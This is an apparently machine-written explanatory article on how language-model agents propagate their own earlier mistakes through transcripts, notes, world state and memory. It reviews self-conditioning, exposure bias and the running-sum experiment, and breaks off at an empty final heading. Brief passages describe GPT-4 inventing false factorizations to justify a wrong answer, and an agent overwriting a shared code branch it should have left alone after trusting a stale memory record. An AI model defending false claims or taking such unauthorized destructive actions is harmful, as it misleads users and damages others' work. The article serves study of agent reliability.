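# How language-model agents are affected by rereading their own mistakes

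## How an agent comes to read its own past

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, a system trained to predict text, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It may search a database, edit files, run code or place an order, then use the result to choose its next action. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and an agent that makes that many will usually get something wrong.

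An agent proceeds by rereading the record of its current task, its notes, and sometimes text it saved from earlier tasks, including any mistakes they contain. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models become more likely to err when the text in front of them contains their own earlier errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Developers keep giving agents more memory in the hope of making them steadier, but it is hard to tell whether memory does that or makes an agent's early deviations persist.

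An agent's memory can come to hold false records without an attacker. Research on memory poisoning deals with false notes that an adversary plants, but *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) examines a memory with no adversary. After the initial step, the agent itself writes every false record, in good faith, from what it has read, so a detector built to catch planted text has nothing to find. The errors discussed here are of this kind.

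### The agent loop

The language model in an agent has no private memory that carries over from one call to the next, and its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same while it works. Information about earlier steps can reach it only through its context, which is all the text it is given when it produces its next output.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model reads the prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces more tokens, which form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The model cannot run anything itself, so the software runs the command, adds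 the request and the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls this surrounding software the harness. The harness runs the tools, retries failed calls and manages memory, so it also controls what the model reads.

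Codex sends the entire history with each request. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the interface to its models works the same way by default. OpenAI's interface has an option to refer back to an earlier response, which reduces traffic, and providers can cache the computation for the unchanged part of a prompt, which reduces processing. Neither method gives the model a memory of events apart from the text.

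As the task goes on, the history grows at its end while the beginning stays the same. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and it includes the reasoning the model produced before its earlier tool calls as well as the calls themselves. At step 40, the model's only record of step 3 is the text that step 3 added to the prompt. An older version of Anthropic's *Messages examples* notes that earlier turns in a conversation do not have to come from Claude, because a developer can supply synthetic ones. Researchers can use the same method to give a model a past it never had and observe what it does next.

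### Four carriers of an early error

Suppose an agent is reconciling a company's payments with its supplier invoices. At step 3 it opens an invoice for $1,480 and records the total as $1,840. The bank statement shows a payment of $1,480, so the company appears to have underpaid the supplier by $360. This mistake can reach later work by four routes.

| Carrier | Who writes it | When the agent rereads it | How to correct it |
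|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The model writes messages and tool calls; the harness adds the results | At every step, until the harness clears or summarizes it | Add a later correction, or have the harness edit the old entry |
| Notes and compaction summaries | Usually the model, during the task | Notes when the agent opens them, often after a context reset; a summary at every step after it is made | Edit the notes file; replace the summary |
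| World state | The agent's actions, through its tools | Only when the agent looks | Take another action, if one can undo the effect |
| Persistent memory | The model, or in some systems the user | At the start of later sessions or tasks, or on demand | Edit or delete the entry, or let it expire |

The transcript is the running record of messages, actions and tool results in the current task. At step 4 it contains both the text of the invoice, with the right figure, and the model's own statement, with the wrong one. An attentive reader could still notice the difference. The model cannot delete its earlier sentence, though. It can only correct the error in a later message, and the error stays in the transcript. The harness could rewrite the sentence in place, but caching works only while the beginning of the prompt stays identical, so a change at step 3 means processing everything after it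 again. Bolin reports that, for this reason, Codex generally appends a new message when settings change mid-conversation instead of editing the earlier one.

An error may also stay in the context after the evidence against it has been removed. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that removes old tool results once the context passes a set size, before the prompt reaches the model. Anthropic explains elsewhere that this clearing drops results the agent can fetch again but keeps the record of the call. In the example, the text of the invoice is removed and the sentence giving $1,840 stays. The agent could reopen the invoice, but it may have less reason to because it no longer sees the two figures together. Anthropic counts this kind of clearing among the safest ways to shorten a context because an agent seldom needs an old result again, but that holds only if the agent read the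 result correctly the first time.

Agents read notes and summaries of their past because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for a single call. When a transcript approaches the limit, the harness may use compaction, which replaces the long record with a short one so that the agent can go on working. Another reason for compaction is that responses get worse as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary, keeping decisions and unresolved problems and discarding redundant tool output. The agent then continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently, which by invoice 150 will not include the invoice from step 3.

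Many agents also keep a notes file. The agent in our example has written "total $1,840, paid $1,480, $360 outstanding", and after a reset that line may be the only record of the episode. The mistaken line looks as reliable as the correct lines around it. A person who opens the file can fix it in seconds if they have a reason to check. Some summaries can't be checked this way. OpenAI describes the item its compaction service returns as opaque and not meant for human readers. Summaries can also leave things out, and a separate body of research covers that failure.

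World state is what is actually true in the agent's environment, whatever the transcript contains. When our agent files its result, the database row for the invoice changes to "part-paid, $360 outstanding". *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) separates the record, which is everything the agent sees about the task, from the world, which is the executable state its actions have produced. The record describes the world, but the description can be wrong. The receipt, which is the environment's reply reporting what an action did, connects the two. Here the receipt correctly confirms that the row was updated, but not that $1,840 was the right number to enter.

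Deleting the mistaken sentence and the mistaken note does not correct the database row, which still records a debt that does not exist. A payment run that night may send the supplier $360, and the agent, reading its edited history, has lost the one sign that anything needed repair. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that if an error also changed the world, pairing a repaired history with the still-damaged world creates a situation that would not arise in an ordinary run of events. They say that a researcher who wants to measure the error's full effect has to go back to a point before the error or change the history and the world together.

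The row can also mislead an agent that queries the database at step 60 and receives "$360 outstanding" as a tool result. The result may not show that the agent entered the figure itself, so the agent can mistake its own misreading for independent confirmation.

Persistent memory is text stored outside the context for use in later sessions or tasks. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code has two sets of memory files. Users write instructions and rules in one, and Claude records what it has learned while working in the other. Both load at the start of every session, but Claude's own notes load only up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. Claude treats both as context, so they influence what it does but don't bind it. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a similar feature for developers who build their own agents. The system automatically adds an instruction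 for the model to look through its memory directory before doing anything else, and to assume that its context might vanish at any moment.

An instruction like that encourages the model to write things down early, when they may not have been confirmed. By contrast, Anthropic advises that in software projects a feature should be marked complete only after an end-to-end test shows that it works. Our agent has no such rule. At the end of the month it stores a lesson: "Payments to this supplier usually fall short of the invoice; record the difference as outstanding." Turning experience into general rules is called consolidation, and here it has removed the figure, the invoice number and the date, the only details a later reader could check.

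*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes two possible effects of an existing error, propagation and reproduction. Propagation is the error's effect on behaviour, as when the lesson leads next month's agent to log another shortfall without reopening the invoice. Reproduction occurs when the error influences a newly stored abstraction. For example, after seeing a second apparent shortfall, next month's agent might write a firmer version of the rule. The new version would be based on two cases, one of them produced by the old version.

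### Three reasons for failure on long tasks

An agent can fail more often on longer tasks simply because errors accumulate at a constant rate, even if its memory has not misled it. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake, it completes *t* steps without error with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without error is about 37%, even though the agent is as reliable on the hundredth step as on the first.

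Long-context degradation is real, and it is caused by the amount of text. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the finding that models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens grows. It attributes this partly to the models' architecture, which relates every token to every other token, so a context of *n* tokens has on the order of *n*² relations to track. It also cites training data, which contains more short sequences than long ones. The decline is gradual, and it would affect even an agent that had made no mistakes. Chen and colleagues insist on distinguishing long contexts from long tasks, because a harness that summarizes aggressively can keep the context short over a task of many steps.

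Self-conditioning is the only one of the three explanations that depends on errors in the transcript. Suppose two copies of the agent are about to read invoice 100, with transcripts of equal length. One transcript has the first 99 totals right, and the other has a fifth of them wrong. If the error rate were constant, or depended only on length, both copies would be equally likely to misread the next invoice. If the copy with the flawed transcript misreads more often, the errors in its history are responsible.

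An inherited error is easy to mistake for self-conditioning. Suppose the agent keeps a running total of what the company owes, and the total is $360 too high after step 3. If the agent adds every remaining invoice correctly, each later total will still be $360 too high because of that one mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore score each update against the previous state, whether or not that state was correct. A correct addition to a wrong total counts as a success, and self-conditioning appears only if the agent starts making new mistakes more often. The four carriers can pass a false value to a later step and can also make new errors there more likely.

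### Notebook or standing premise

The argument for giving agents memory is that they need notes for the same reason as a person doing long, detailed work, which is to avoid depending on recall. An agent needs them even more because it is liable to lose its context. Anthropic gives the example of Claude playing a Pokémon game, in which the model keeps tallies over thousands of steps, reads its notes after each reset and continues training sequences that last for hours. By this reasoning, a written record should help keep an agent on track, and a recorded mistake can also be useful because it shows where something needs fixing.

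Rereading its own records may also lead an agent into mistakes. *StateWise* (2026) examines failures in which a stored record that is incorrect, outdated or applied outside its proper scope changes what an agent does and leads to a bad result. In its example, a coding agent has an outdated record that a branch of a shared codebase is unprotected, and it overwrites a branch it should have left alone. *StateWise* states that "The failure begins before the action." Because the action follows sensibly from the record, a reviewer who looked only at the agent's reasoning might find nothing wrong with it.

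In the invoice example, the two expectations differ on what happens the following month, when the agent opens its memory and reads the line about this supplier. It may check the line against the original invoice, find $1,480, and correct both the database and the lesson. Or it may accept the shortfall as fact and read the new invoice already expecting a difference.

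## Why a text predictor tends to continue its own mistakes

Whether an agent checks an earlier claim or builds on it depends on how its language model responds to flawed text. Researchers have proposed several reasons why reading one mistake should make another more likely. One is that the model saw plenty of flawed text in training and continues such text with more of the same. Another, in tension with the first, is that the model saw too little text like its own flawed output and does badly because the situation is unfamiliar.

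### More of the same

A language model learns most of its abilities by predicting the next token in text that people wrote. At each position it gives every token a probability, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. If the writer made a mistake there, the mistake counts as the right prediction. Mistakes come in clusters, since a programmer who left one bug in a file has probably left others. To predict such files well, a model has to give further bugs a higher probability after the first one. Sinha and colleagues give a similar explanation for self-conditioning.

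*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports a test that fits this explanation. It describes Codex, a language model trained further on Python code. The researchers took 30 problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with automatic tests, and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each. These solutions often ran without errors but gave incorrect answers, for example because a count was off by one. For each of 158 problems, the researchers first showed the model three worked examples, either all correct or all buggy. The new problem was never among the examples, so the model had no buggy solution to copy.

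Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. Adding a comment with an instruction to write correct code despite any earlier bugs helped only a little. The researchers thought it unlikely that the model's unfamiliarity with buggy examples was a large factor, because public code on GitHub contains plenty of similar errors.

The growing gap is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which studies cases where larger models do worse, reports that larger versions of Codex still wrote more correct code after buggy examples than smaller versions did. If a small model solves few problems under any conditions, its score can't fall much, so the gap would probably widen somewhat as ability grew, whatever the cause.

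The damage looks far greater when the bug is in the program that the model has to finish. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four code models, which correctly finished between 41% and 55% of partial HumanEval programs at the first attempt. When the partial program contained a potential bug, they finished between 0.5% and 3.1%, which was worse than the 4% to 9% they managed with no partial program at all. Much of this loss occurs because the flawed line stays in the finished program unless the model writes around it. Sometimes the models' usual completions did not change when the bug was added. In other cases the completions changed a great deal and still failed, probably because such workarounds are rare in good code. Those failures would then come from too little practice with workarounds rather than from imitating a bad programmer.

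Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied what happens after a model starts an answer wrongly, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions that a model cannot reliably answer without working through several steps. One set asked whether a number is prime, another whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a series of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before any working. ChatGPT was right on about 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on about 17%.

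After giving a wrong answer, the models went on to justify it. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and offered the factorization 13 × 745, which equals 9685. When asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said it was not. Across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims when they were presented separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing. They attribute it to the opening word staying in the context, where a coherent continuation has to support it.

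Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the wrong answers, eliminating them on the senator questions and cutting them to 10% or less on the primes and 30% or less on the flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim it could reject when asked about it separately. The researchers did not test whether replacing a wrong opening word with the right one would make the false claims disappear. Also, the correct reply to every follow-up question they print is "no", so a model that tends to say "no" to such questions would seem to recognise its errors.

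### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, when a model predicts each word from the genuine text before it, and use, when it predicts from text it has partly written itself. That text may contain errors unlike any in the training data.

The mathematics comes from imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions, such as how a driver steers. Ross and Bagnell proved the central result in 2010, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates and extends it. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability *ε* in the situations the expert encounters. The learner's expected total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as *T*<sup>2</sup>*ε*.

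A short argument shows where the square comes from. Until its first mistake, the learner meets the same situations as the expert. The chance that the first mistake falls at step *t* is therefore no more than *ε*<sub>*t*</sub>, the learner's error rate at that step on the expert's path. Its training guarantees nothing about what it does afterwards, so in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at that step and at every later one, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives:

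extra cost ≤ Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *ε*<sub>*t*</sub>(*T* − *t* + 1) ≤ *T* · Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> = *T* · *Tε* = *T*<sup>2</sup>*ε*

The guarantee improves if the learner has an error rate of *ε* in the situations it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. It then makes *Tε* mistakes on average over a task of *T* steps. Suppose one wrong action can add at most *u* to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert starts out doing every step and the learner takes the steps over one at a time, each handover adds at most *u* times the chance of a mistake at that step. The extra loss is therefore at most *uTε*, which grows linearly with the length of the task. *u* is a small constant if the expert can correct a mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as *T* if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, and the advantage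 then disappears.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence from its previous output. The expected number of wrong outputs is *T*/2 − [1 − (1 − 2*ε*)<sup>*T*+1</sup>]/(4*ε*) + 1/2. For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives these values:

| Steps | Linear growth (*uTε*, with *u* = 1) | Wrong outputs in the example | Quadratic bound (*T*<sup>2</sup>*ε*) |
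|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the number of wrong outputs by about 3.6. At 100 steps, the quadratic bound allows every output to be wrong, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The learner in this example never gets worse. In the formula, each step has a 1% chance of switching the output from right to wrong or back again. A hundred steps contain one switch on average, and the other wrong outputs follow from it, like the running totals after the misread invoice. Inherited errors can therefore make an agent's total errors grow quadratically with the number of steps, without any self-conditioning. The theorem allows for self-conditioning, since it puts no limit on the error rate after the first mistake, but it does not imply that the rate will rise.

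Ross and colleagues propose a training method, DAgger, that aims to guarantee that total error grows linearly rather than quadratically with the length of the task. The learner acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to its training data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to get back on track, and proves that on some problems consulting an expert in this way cannot do better than plain copying.

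Language models may be well short of the worst case. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue openings made of genuine text, its own text, genuine text with the words shuffled, or random words. If errors accumulated, the model should have continued its own text noticeably worse than genuine text, and the difference should have grown with the length of the opening.

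Genuine openings improved the automatic scores by only about 1% over the model's own, and the advantage did not grow as the openings lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Human raters, scoring quality from 0 to 5, gave an average of 3.61 after 60-word genuine openings and 3.59 after the model's own. Serious harm required much heavier corruption of the text. Replacing 30% of the words with random ones lowered the scores by about 10%. Even after shuffled openings, the damage faded as the model kept writing, an ability the researchers call self-recovery.

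These results are evidence against the idea that any mistake makes a text generator's later output get steadily worse. They are weaker evidence about whether an agent gets its facts right, because the quality score covered how grammatical, informative and logical the writing was, and a fluent continuation can still be false. In one of the printed samples, the model follows its own opening with a smooth sentence in which Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam flies Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. Wrong numbers can also be harder to notice than shuffled words, since "total $1,840" reads as well as "total $1,480". He et al. also note that a model that ignored its context completely would pass their test.

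Later evidence indicates that the mismatch matters when a model has to correct itself. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to notice and fix them. The training brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. The models were much worse at correcting their own errors than the artificial ones, even though the artificial errors covered the models' own kinds of error well. Even when a model caught its mistake, it often repeated it. The linear guarantee similarly applies only to a learner that does well in the situations its own behaviour produces.

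### Learning from bad examples

In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given a few product reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", a model can label the next one. An agent's transcript also works as a set of examples, and if many of the totals recorded in it are wrong, they are examples of careless work as well as of the format.

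To test what models learn from false examples, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave several models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, with the labels either all correct or all swapped according to a fixed rule. After 40 examples, the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points lower with the swapped labels. Tasks with more than two labels showed that GPT-J had learned the false rule and wasn't just guessing, because it chose the label the rule called for about twice as often as it had with no examples.

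The researchers then read off the models' answers partway through the stack of layers that process text. Accuracy with true and false examples was similar in the early layers, then diverged at a particular depth. With swapped labels, GPT-J was right 37% of the time, but 48% when the researchers disabled the layers after the sixteenth. They traced part of the effect to certain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Removing five heads that copied labels from earlier examples, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between true and false examples by 39% on average over 14 datasets and hardly changed accuracy with true examples.

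This intervention shows that copying from earlier examples causes part of the damage. But it left more than half of the gap unexplained. The researchers also supplied the false labels, so the models were not reading their own errors.

### An error-prone author

A model might treat the text so far as evidence about who wrote it, and then predict what that author would write next. If the text contains mistakes, the model might therefore predict more of them, much as someone who finds three wrong totals on a page may begin to doubt the bookkeeper. Sinha and colleagues suggest this when they liken self-conditioning to shifts of personality in long conversations, in this case towards a personality that makes errors.

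Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, shows how quickly a model could make such an inference. Suppose a model initially assumes that 99% of bookkeepers are careful and make errors 1% of the time, while 1% are careless and make errors 20% of the time. Before it has seen any work, it should expect an error in about 1.2% of entries. If the first entry is wrong, the probability that the bookkeeper is careless rises to 17%, and the expected error rate rises to about 4%. If the second is wrong too, the probability rises to 80% and the expected error rate to about 16%. A run of correct entries would lower both again.

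Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* that in-context learning approximates this kind of updating. Their formula includes one term for the probability the model initially assigns to each task and another for how efficiently it learns from examples. It accurately predicted when examples in the prompt would bring back behaviour that later training had suppressed. If errors follow the same formula, training could make the careless bookkeeper very improbable at the start, but a long enough run of mistakes would still make it probable again.

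The formula does not require the model to represent an author, because the hypotheses could also be rules such as "these labels are swapped". The buggy examples in the Codex experiment were attempts at other problems, so the model must have picked up something more general than a particular wrong answer. It may have inferred that the programmer was careless, or learned that code in this file tends to have a subtle flaw, and the test results would look the same in either case.

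### What experiments can tell apart

Confusion and imitation should produce different patterns of wrong answers. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) showed models conversations in which they appeared to have already given the same wrong answer several times before the user asked the question again. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers drew the wrong answer at random, so it was often one the model would have been unlikely to choose. On graduate-level science questions with four options, between 75% and 99% of the wrong answers from seven small models matched the planted one after ten planted replies. A model picking at random among the three wrong options would have matched it about a third of the time.

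Answers also became more uniform. One of the models, Gemma 2 9B, varied its choices over repeated attempts when it had no planted replies to read, but settled on a single option for every question when it had ten. If the planted replies had only confused the model because they were unfamiliar, its answers should have become more varied. Correct replies also made answers more uniform. On three of five coding problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an identical solution in all 50 attempts once a working solution appeared as its own earlier replies.

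It is also possible to separate the wording of a failed action from the news that it failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six small models were to repeat a failed tool call, first before the attempt was in the transcript and then with the call and its error message added. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan also scored the same call followed by a neutral acknowledgement that mentioned neither success nor failure. This divides the rise in log-probability exactly into two parts:

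total rise = (neutral record − no record) + (failure record − neutral record)

The first bracket measures the effect of having the call's text in the context, which accounted for 83% of the rise. The meaning of the error message slightly encouraged repetition in tool calls and slightly discouraged it in program repair. So the models did respond to the message in program repair, but copying had a larger effect. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the measure covers only repetition of the same call, not new kinds of mistakes.

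Larger models are influenced by more than the exact wording of earlier mistakes, according to Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Contextual Drag*. They tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20%. New attempts also shared the structure of the old errors, as measured by the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one chain of reasoning into that of another. This effect, which they call contextual drag, persisted when the model received outside feedback, and even when it had correctly judged the earlier attempt to be wrong.

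It is still unclear whether a model is especially influenced by its own errors. In Nam and colleagues' coding test, accuracy fell by 36% on average after five wrong replies attributed to the model, and by 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user. On spatial problems, accuracy fell by nearly the same amount in both cases. On controversial claims, models abandoned their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own, but in only 18% when it came from the user. The researchers suspect that errors a model really made would have a stronger effect than planted ones. This is hard to test because a model that got one item wrong may find the next similar item difficult anyway, which is why researchers plant errors.

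The idea that the model imitates an error-prone author remains a conjecture. It would gain support if one kind of mistake made unrelated kinds more common, for instance if misspelled notes led an agent to add up invoices less accurately, because copying and pattern-matching would not explain that. The idea that the effect arises because mistakes cluster in training text is also untested. A researcher could train one model on text in which mistakes cluster and another on text with the same number of mistakes scattered at random, then give both the same flawed history. If the clustering explanation is right, only the first model should make more mistakes after reading it.

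## The running-sum experiment that isolated the effect

To test whether earlier errors cause new ones, researchers need a task with easy steps, answers that are clearly right or wrong, and a history they can alter without changing anything else. Sinha and colleagues designed one for their paper on self-conditioning, in which the model looks up numbers and adds them. They released the paper in September 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

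### The task

An agent that books flights may have a sound plan, such as checking each flight's times, baggage allowance and price, and still make a mistake when it checks the fortieth flight. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only how well models carry out a plan, so they gave them the plan and all the information they needed. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, finds its number, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total.

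The researchers drew new numbers for every run, so no model could have memorized them in training. They chose short words and small numbers to limit mistakes caused by how models split text into tokens. The range of numbers was still wide enough that a model with a wrong total would rarely get back to the right one by luck.

The three turns below use values from the paper's sample dictionary. The model's answers are invented, and one contains an error.

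| Turn | Word and value | True total | Model's answer | Correct update? (turn accuracy) | No error so far? (task accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | coach, −31 | 57 | 67 | No | No |
| 3 | doubt, −64 | −7 | 3 | Yes | No |

In turn 2 the model subtracts 21 instead of 31. Its answer in turn 3 is still ten too high, but 67 − 64 is 3, so the update itself is correct.

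Both measures are averages over many runs. If this were one of 100 runs and the other 99 were flawless, turn accuracy would be 100%, 99% and 100% over the three turns, and task accuracy would be 100%, 99% and 99%. Task accuracy can never rise. Turn accuracy stays level as long as the error rate is constant, so a steady fall in turn accuracy means the model is getting worse at the same simple step.

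This way of scoring can make a model that corrects its mistakes seem to be making new ones. If the model had noticed its slip and answered −7 in turn 3, that would count as an error in turn accuracy, because 67 − 64 is not −7. This is unlikely to matter much for models that answer directly, because to correct a mistake they would have to add up the whole history again in one go. Without written reasoning, even Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the largest models in the study, could not handle more than six words in a single turn.

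The researchers first let seven models work through the task undisturbed, with 100 runs each: Alibaba's Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma3 models (4 to 27 billion). All but the smallest in each family got the first turn right every time. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. Turn accuracy fell steadily as the runs went on, although a constant error rate of about 5% per turn would have been enough to produce that many runs with errors.

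Models remained almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. When they received each number directly and added it to their own running total, accuracy fell slowly, and much less than in the full task. The difficulty seems to come from keeping a total while also looking things up. About a tenth of answers broke the required format, which also counted as an error. Qwen3-8B broke the format more often because it tried to write out the addition in the space meant for the total.

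### Replacing the model's past

At turn 100 the transcript is longer than at turn 1 and contains more mistakes. Either difference could explain the fall in turn accuracy. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share would be wrong. They then measured how often the model answered turn 100 correctly.

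The loss since turn 1 with a fully correct history measures long-context degradation, and any further loss with errors in the history measures self-conditioning:

total loss = (turn 1 − turn 100 with a correct history) + (turn 100 with a correct history − turn 100 with errors)

In a made-up example, a model scores 100% at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 after a correct history, and 60% at turn 100 when half of the earlier answers are wrong. Long-context degradation then accounts for a drop of 10 percentage points, and self-conditioning for another 30.

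The comparison isolates the effect of the errors because the two histories have the same length, words and layout, and differ only in the totals. However, the researchers planted the errors, and a model's own mistakes might have a larger or smaller effect on it.

Both kinds of loss appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a fully correct history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. This steady trend is better evidence than a single comparison between a clean history and a flawed one, because a quirk of one history would be unlikely to produce it.

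Nam and colleagues also planted wrong replies in conversations and found signs that the number of mistakes matters. They expected models to be most easily misled on problems that were already hard for the models. That link generally weakened as the researchers planted more mistakes, which suggested to them that enough bad replies can mislead a model even on problems it could initially handle.

### What larger models gain

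When the history was correct, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and three very large ones were nearly perfect: Kimi K2 (about a trillion parameters), DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion) and Qwen3-235B. A long history alone did these three almost no harm, but their accuracy still fell consistently as Sinha and colleagues added errors to it. The exception was the Qwen3 family with its reasoning mode switched on, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong.

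The researchers argue in the main text that greater size does not reduce self-conditioning, but claim in a figure caption that it increases it. The first claim is safer. A model that is almost always right after a correct history has more accuracy to lose than one that already fails often, so a bigger drop doesn't necessarily mean that it is more sensitive to errors. The researchers also gave the largest models only 20 to 50 runs because of the cost, so a single run changes the score by two to five percentage points, which is too much to rank models by small differences.

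Larger models are still better at long tasks. In the undisturbed runs, they completed more turns before making an error, and this benefit did not seem to shrink over the sizes tested. Because their first mistake comes later, self-conditioning also starts later, but size does not protect a model whose history is already full of mistakes.

Some models that did well over 100 turns lost accuracy steadily when the researchers made the task longer. The paper presents this as self-conditioning that emerges later. But the context also grew during those runs, and there was no comparison with a corrected history, so the decline could be due to length.

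### Attempts to prevent it

As a possible remedy, Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total at every turn and, if necessary, add up the whole history again before processing the new word. The Gemma3 models, which wrote out their reasoning for this test, did better at first. But checking produced so much text that they used up their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply than it had without checking.

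Keeping a running total for 100 turns takes 100 additions, while starting again from zero at every turn takes 1 + 2 + … + 100, or 5,050. Each addition is another chance to make a mistake. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from the instruction, and their written reasoning contained arithmetic mistakes made during the check.

Majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer wins, helped Gemma3 12B only slightly. Written reasoning helped far more, even though the researchers gave the model as many extra tokens for voting as reasoning would have used. Voting removes mistakes that differ between answers. It probably helps less here because all the answers start from the same flawed history, which can push them in the same direction.

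Removing old turns worked better. With a sliding window, the model sees only its most recent turns, and Gemma3 12B performed considerably better as the window shrank. If a model gets 10% of its updates wrong, a history of 99 turns will contain about ten bad updates, but a window of five updates will contain none about 59% of the time.

Removing earlier turns from the context does not correct the running total. If the last visible answer is ten too high, the model will carry the extra ten forward, as in turn 3 of the example. A smaller window also shortens the context, so hiding errors may not account for all of the improvement.

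The method works because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word, which is unusual for a task. An agent reconciling invoices may need a credit note from 80 steps ago, which a sliding window would have discarded. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the window suits only tasks without such long-range links, though they see promise in other ways of keeping errors out of the context.

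*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares full histories of ordinary conversations with four much shorter versions, including one that keeps the user's messages and drops all of the model's replies. Models could often answer about as well with the shorter histories. In some conversations, keeping the old replies carried errors, false claims or quirks of style into later turns. Because other conversations do depend on earlier replies, the researchers trained a classifier to decide when to leave them out.

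### Searching for the effect in real failures

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read annotators' explanations of what went wrong in a published collection of failed runs, looking for agents that had repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. The runs came from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that often require web searches; ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They estimated that roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop resembled self-conditioning.

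These percentages are weak evidence that self-conditioning caused the failures. In one WebShop run, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Its failed searches may have led it to try more of the same, or it may have known no better way to search and would have done the same with a clean transcript. To find out which, a researcher would have to remove the failed searches and let the agent continue from the same point.

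The collection also contains only failures, so it leaves out agents that repeated a mistake several times and then recovered. The percentages therefore cannot show whether an early error makes failure more likely. The labels that matched the search were broad. They covered plans that were too long or illogical because of earlier errors, and agents that blamed the wrong cause for a failure. Sinha and colleagues caution that judging whether a step in these tasks was correct is subjective, which is why they rely on the running sum.

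### A counter that keeps going

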